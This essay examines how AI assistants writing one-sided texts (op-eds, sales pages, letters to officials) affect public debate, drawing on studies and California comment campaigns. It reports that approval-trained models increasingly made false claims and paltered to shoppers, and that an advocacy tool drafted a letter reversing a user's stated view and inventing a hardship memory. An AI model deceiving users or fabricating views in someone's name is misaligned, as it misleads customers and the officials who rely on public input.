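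In one test, a shopping assistant helped a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G on a phone. The researchers varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. When it had no information about the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% afterward. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's ability to track the facts had not declined to the same degree, but what it told customers depended on them much less than before.

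Paltering also became more common after the training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language worsened customers' choices. They found that the harm from paltering nearly doubled after the training and became greater than the harm from unsupported claims.

In these tests, the customer was also the AI's user. A shopper who only reads an AI-written sales page is worse off because she can't ask the AI a follow-up question. The seller can, but may be happy with a page that misleads readers with true statements.

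Asking a model for one side can have a similar effect without special training. When the researchers added a left- or right-wing viewpoint to political prompts, paltering (misleading with true statements) rose from 0% to 19% of responses by Meta's larger Llama-3.3-70B, and empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36%. All four kinds of misleading language the study measured also became more common when a model had to serve a company's interests as well as the user's. The human raters agreed very little about what counted as misleading, but when at least 80% of them gave the same answer, the AI judge's answer always matched theirs.

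### What a user can bring about by asking

The fixed-message experiments and the results on viewpoints and on asking for facts are the best guide for the resident's op-ed. They suggest a modest effect on the tenant, some risk of paltering, and a risk of false claims that grows with the number of facts she asks for. She can reduce both risks by asking for fewer claims and checking each one. The rise in deception that El and Zou found doesn't apply to her, because it came from training a model to win over an audience, and she isn't training one.

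It is harder to tell how far the shopping assistant's results apply to general assistants. Developers train those on people's approval too, so every user's request goes to a model with some of the same training. How much of the damage carries over depends on what else the developer rewards. Liang and colleagues rewarded little besides immediate satisfaction, and their models were small and are now old, so an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT won't necessarily behave as badly.

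Users can also optimize a text without training a model, by generating several versions and choosing one. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the most promising of 12 replies without changing the model that wrote them. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, people picked one message from five AI drafts, and their choices were perhaps a point more persuasive than the other AI messages, a difference that could be due to chance. A seller can choose by sales, which are a better guide than her own taste. She can order twenty versions of the sleep remedy page, show each to a few hundred visitors and keep the one that sells best. If that page calls the remedy safe with any medicine, she has selected a dangerous claim without asking for one.

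## What changes when many users make the same request

The resident's op-ed will probably change few minds, and the tenant knows that opinion pages argue for one side, so an assistant may well do nothing wrong by writing it. That doesn't mean assistants may write one for everybody who asks. A few hundred people a day cutting across a lawn will wear a path, even though one person crossing it leaves no mark.

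The resident decides only about her own op-ed, so she can say that the overall result will be much the same whatever she does. An assistant can't say this, because the same model answers everyone. If it writes her op-ed, it will also write one for each of the thousands of people whose requests look like hers, so its answer is in effect a policy for that type of request. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its model to think this way, by imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best overall.

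According to the *argument from aggregation*, an assistant should judge the practice of writing one-sided texts, because the practice could be harmful even if no single text is. Refusing to write them would also be a policy, and it would turn away everyone with a good reason to ask. So the argument works only if people request such texts often enough to matter, and if many of them together do some harm that one doesn't.

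### How much published text comes from AI

Nobody can count the one-sided texts that users have requested, because the request doesn't appear on the page, so researchers can only look for text that an AI seems to have written. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through Pangram, the detector that readers used on Druckenmiller's op-ed. Pangram labeled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 3.9% a mix of human and AI writing, about 9% in all. The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, which probably include the resident's.

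The researchers also tested about 45,000 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of these papers' opinion pieces and 0.71% of their news articles, so opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged. Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI writing, and most were by guest contributors. Veteran columnists hardly ever used AI.

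For the version of their study published in 2026, Russell and colleagues checked 100 flagged newspaper articles by hand and found only five disclosures of AI use, so few readers could have known about it.

They also checked 100 news articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 it had labeled human-written, and found at least one made-up or false claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. AI may not account for the whole difference, since a newspaper that prints unedited AI text may also be careless in other ways. Still, these errors appeared in published articles, even though the newspapers had a named editor.

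A year later, Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reported a smaller count by the news site Semafor. Of 310 guest pieces the same three national papers had published over the previous month, Pangram rated 10 as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI. The combined 16% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4.56%, which included staff columnists. Albergotti was surprised the number was so low.

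Institutions also use AI for their own writing. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers job postings, consumer complaints, and press releases from companies and the United Nations. The researchers fitted statistical models to texts from 2021 or earlier, then used them to track the growth of AI-assisted writing from 2022 onward.

Detectable AI content has also risen significantly in American political campaigns. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and social media posts from a pool of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. They found that campaigns often didn't disclose that they used AI. State laws on deceptive AI content seemed to have little effect on AI use, except perhaps in federal races, where candidates in states with such laws used modestly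 less.

Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a Wesleyan Media Project estimate that campaigns had spent nearly $80 million broadcasting AI ads for the 2026 midterm elections. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026) gives a count more than twice as high, and over 3,000 times the figure for 2024. Much of this money went on video, so it is better evidence that campaigns want AI than that they use it to write.

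### How far to trust the detectors

False alarms can't explain much of the newspaper result. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one. At that rate, about 3 of the 3,420 opinion pieces from summer 2025 would be false alarms, but Pangram flagged about 156. Some caution is still warranted because two of the study's authors built Pangram, and people who read a lot of AI text may have begun to write like it.

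Even a good detector can be unfair to a particular writer. One rated a column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, as 100% AI. Schnell told Semafor that the column came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. Schnell, who is from Venezuela, also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

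Detectors also miss some AI-assisted writing. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles by March 2025. It flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors acknowledged using a language model, perhaps because many of those authors used it only to fix their grammar. But if the detector caught 40% of all AI-assisted papers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the true share of AI-assisted papers would be (11.2 − 1) ÷ (40 − 1), or about 26%.

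In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) corrected for both kinds of error in a sample of more than 5 million web pages. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia's, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include small businesses' sites like the one selling the sleep remedy.

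Much AI writing isn't meant to persuade anyone. In the newspaper audit, weather reports had the highest rate of AI writing. But AI writing is common enough that an assistant's policy on one-sided texts affects many readers.

### What officials learn from a letter

A transport official who gets the shop owner's letter learns what she thinks and that she cared enough to write. Suppose 50 people would spend an evening trying to stop the bus lane, and another 950 would spend only five minutes. The official gets 50 letters if writing one takes an evening, and 1,000 if an assistant cuts that to five minutes.

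If he doesn't know about assistants, he will think that twenty times as many people are desperate to stop the lane. If he does know, he has a fuller count of the people who oppose it, but he can no longer pick out the 50 who may lose their livelihoods. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, worries about losing this information in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. He argues that public comment works partly because it takes some effort, and asks, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

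Officials who count letters are easier to mislead than officials who read them. Some American agencies now use AI to sort public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool that judges whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. Counting these positions could be useful if each comment came from a person who held the view. Two recent campaigns in California show how that condition can fail.

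### The letters about gas heaters

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, was considering rules that would put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, though an agenda item usually draws a handful of comments, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Many of the members who explained their votes mentioned concerned citizens, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026).

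The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. His lobbying firm's clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using AI in this campaign, though the company offers AI to personalize messages. The air district hasn't established that an AI wrote the emails.

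The agency's staff contacted 172 of the people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two said they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about one. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent. Five replies are too few to show who is right. Even if they were a random sample, three denials out of five would be consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the apparent senders knowing nothing about the emails. Among other warning signs, one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

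It is also uncertain whether the emails decided the vote. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have a reason to say so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. Still, the vote would have been tied if one member had changed sides.

If somebody sent letters in the names of people who didn't know about them, even the first letter was wrong, and we don't need the argument from aggregation to condemn it. The number of letters matters here mainly because it makes forgery hard to catch. An official can phone the one shop owner who wrote to him, but can't phone 20,000 people.

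### The letter that changed sides

The second campaign concerned Paramount's attempt to take over another film company, Warner Bros. Discovery. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued with 11 other states to block the merger. In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, warning that the state could lose thousands of jobs because of the case, and offered to help them write to Bonta.

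Rachel Antell, an archival producer who opposes the merger, tried the group's website and described the result in The Contrarian. The site invited her to describe a time when she or someone close to her had struggled to make ends meet. She instead typed 14 words thanking Bonta for working to block the merger. The tool drafted an email in her name urging him to drop his opposition to it. The email also described a time when "finding consistent work felt impossible", although she had mentioned no such experience.

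Antell had agreed to let the site use her words to prepare a message, but she had not agreed to the opinion or the memory in the draft. The draft stayed in her email account until she chose to send it, so she could stop it from reaching Bonta. Tanner Kelly, the group's spokesperson, says the software helps people tell real stories. He later wrote to her that she had "uncovered something that should not have happened", but pointed out that she had submitted a contrary answer to see how the system would react. She accepts that she knew what kind of campaign it was. When she wrote again in The Contrarian, the group had closed the survey but had not announced a check of earlier letters.

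We can't tell from one failed draft how many others went wrong. But most people who use such a site aren't testing it, and people often approve a suggestion they would never have written. A busy person who trusts the site might send the draft unread. If she reads it but changes only the ending, Bonta still gets an invented account of hardship signed by a real person.

A campaign can mislead officials even if every sender agreed to the letter sent in their name. Antell also reports a community member's allegation about the same group's earlier campaign to keep surveillance cameras in Knoxville, Tennessee. The site allegedly generated a letter to the county commission for people whose answers favored the cameras, but gave no such option to people who were opposed or undecided. If so, the commission couldn't see the people the site had screened out, just as the shopper saw only four good test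 results out of ten.

### Causes that nobody would have written for

When writing an op-ed takes an afternoon, some people with a weak argument notice the weakness as they write, and others decide the op-ed isn't worth the trouble. Suppose a town has 100 people with a good argument and 100 with a weak one. If 60 of the first group and 20 of the second finish their op-eds, 75% of the op-eds come from people with a good argument. If an assistant helps 95 people in each group finish, the share drops to 50%.

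These invented numbers are based on the assumption that requiring effort favors good causes, but often it favors people with free time or the money to hire a writer. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on AI comments to public agencies, mentions Objector, a British service that drafts objections to building plans within minutes. The couple who created it had spent, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a building near their home into a mosque. Their effort shows how strongly they felt, but not whether their objections were sound.

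Objector also ranks possible grounds for objection as high, medium or low impact. An assistant could similarly tell the resident privately that one of her arguments is weak. This would restore some of the filtering that effort used to provide, but based on the quality of her arguments instead of her stamina, though she could ignore the advice.

The loss of the filter matters less where someone else selects what readers see. An opinion page has room for only a few pieces a day, so extra submissions give the editor more to read but not the page's readers. By contrast, a shop's website accepts nearly every review, and a public agency generally has to accept every comment.

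### Many signatures and one set of reasons

When neighbors write separately, each may have noticed something different. Suppose a council member wants to know whether drivers speed on a certain street, and she starts at even odds. Each resident is 1.5 times as likely to complain of speeding if drivers speed as if they don't. After ten complaints from people who each watched the road for themselves, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so she should be 98% confident that drivers speed.

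But suppose ten people ask the same assistant for a letter opposing a new bar on that street, and it adds a complaint about speeding to every draft because such letters often include one. If it would have done so for any street, she has learned nothing about speeding on this one and should stay at 50%. She is likely to become more confident anyway, because she sees ten signatures and doesn't know that the complaint came from the assistant.

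Traditional form letters create the same problem, but officials can recognize them by their identical wording. An assistant can express one argument in ten different ways, and the more the wording varies, the more the letters look like independent reports. CiviClick sells help with writing custom letters, while older campaigns mostly relied on repetitive ones.

A model that many people use can also spread its mistakes. If it overstates a city's bus fare by a dollar, everyone who asks it for a letter about fares may repeat the error. Developers train models on text from the web, so the next model may learn from those letters if they appear online. Visokay and colleagues warn that earlier models increasingly influence the style and conventions of newer ones in this way.

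### Who gets the most out of it

AI could make public debate more equal, since the resident can now get the kind of help executives pay ghostwriters for, at little or no cost. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers' campaigns produced significantly more AI content than incumbents' campaigns, which tend to have more staff and money. This fits the idea that AI helps the weaker side catch up, although challengers may just be less cautious.

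But the text still has to reach people. CiviClick had a database of people to contact, while the resident has the address of her local paper. When everyone can get a good draft, whoever can distribute more drafts has the advantage. Money still matters for advertising. According to Nieman Lab, about 90% of the AI-generated ads in the midterms came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, though both parties could use the same tools.

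Users also differ in skill. A sleep remedy seller who tests twenty versions of her page on visitors will get more from the same assistant than a competitor who publishes the first draft. A writer who doesn't check the assistant's factual claims may harm her cause.

### The case for helping everyone

Defenders of the practice can point out that none of this began with AI. Antell notes that when the Federal Communications Commission proposed in 2017 to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. Long before that, public relations firms wrote op-eds for clients and advocacy groups handed out form letters. Someone who agrees with a form letter can sign it in good faith.

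People who struggle to write have the most to gain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considers AI tools especially valuable for people who face barriers to taking part, including those with disabilities. A shop owner who speaks English as a second language may know more about her street than anyone who writes to officials about it, but without help she might not write at all. If officials give more weight to messages that took effort to write, they penalize her because writing is harder for her.

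Attempts to keep AI text out can also silence people. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the California bill partly because officials might wrongly decide that a comment or records request came from an AI. Checking would mean questioning people who are entitled to comment anonymously. Schnell's complaint about detectors suggests who would be questioned most often.

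An assistant that writes in favor of the cap will also write against it. If the resident's opponents use it too, the town gets strong articles on both sides, and the tenant may be better informed than when only a few confident people wrote to the paper. This argument applies the lawyers' defense of one-sidedness to public debate, and it depends on whether opposing texts actually offset each other.

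### When opposing texts cancel out

Suppose the first article for a side moves a reader's support for the cap by 3 points out of 100, and each further article for that side moves it 80% as much as the one before. Then *n* articles move it by 15 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) points, which can never exceed 15. A reader who sees every article ends up here:

| Articles for the cap | Articles against | Net shift toward the cap, in points |
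|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 13.4 |

When opposing sides publish equal numbers of articles, their effects cancel exactly. Unequal numbers nearly cancel if both sides have plenty. Twenty articles against ten have less effect than two against one, because by then readers have heard most of either side's persuasive points. So an assistant that multiplies everyone's output could make debate fairer, provided the smaller side still has a fair number of articles. It does the most harm when one side has ten articles and the other has one or none.

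Most people don't read everything, though. If the tenant reads one of twenty articles, ten on each side, it moves him 3 points one way or the other. The average shift across the town is zero, but each reader has seen only one side. Even if he reads two at random, there is a 47% chance that both argue for the same side. When people read only one article each, the average shift depends only on the ratio of articles on each side. Two thousand articles against one thousand shift average opinion by 1 point, just as two against one would, so extra volume no longer reduces the larger side's advantage.

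Canceling can also destroy information. Suppose 900 people on the bus route oppose the lane and 100 support it, and all of them write to the official. Then a campaign on each side sends 5,000 fake letters. He now has 5,900 letters against the lane and 5,100 for it. The fake letters cancel out, but they make a nine-to-one majority look like a close split.

False claims from opposing sides don't cancel out. If one article invents a figure for lost sunlight and another invents a figure for rents, a reader who believes both has two false beliefs, even if his opinion of the cap hasn't changed. Texts from both sides also take time to read. An official who gets 10,000 letters from each side has much more to read than one who gets ten, and may stop reading.

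Some kinds of text have almost no one arguing the other side. Rival blender companies praise their own blenders and may have no idea that this one's motor cuts out. Other sellers of herbal remedies have no reason to publicize a dangerous interaction that their own products share. The bus riders would have a strong case against the shop owner's letter, but each of them has less at stake than she does, and they don't know the letter exists.

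### Which requests should get a different answer

The balance argument is fairly convincing for the resident's op-ed. Both sides of the debate over building heights have vocal supporters, an editor limits how many pieces appear, and her opponents can use an assistant too. If the assistant refused everyone's requests for op-eds, people who employ writers would keep their advantage. The argument is much weaker for reviews and sales pages, so the assistant should insist on including the missing fact in those, whatever the user wants.

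Letters to officials lie in between, and it matters how many each user requests. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated. That would also exclude the shop owner who needed help with her English. The amendments to the bill that the California committee proposed in June 2026 made a better distinction. They would let people use AI for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume was "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation", but make it illegal to knowingly use AI to pretend that a person had contacted the agency when they hadn't.

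An assistant could follow much the same policy. It would help the shop owner write her letter, but decline to write 400 letters in the names of people who aren't in the conversation. A campaigner could get around this by starting 400 separate conversations, and only the developer could detect that. OpenAI already treats volume as a reason to refuse when it bans campaign messages produced at scale, though the ban covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures.

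The assistant can also make honest letters more informative by asking what the user has seen herself. If the shop owner says delivery trucks block the sidewalk every morning at eight, the official gets an observation that no other letter contains. If she has nothing to add, a short note saying she opposes the lane would be more accurate than five paragraphs of reasons the assistant supplied.

That still wouldn't show the official how many people care or how much, because a letter no longer takes an evening to write. He will have to ask a random sample of people along the route. 200 people would be enough to estimate the share who oppose the lane to within about seven percentage points, however many letters arrive, and he could also ask them how much they stand to lose.
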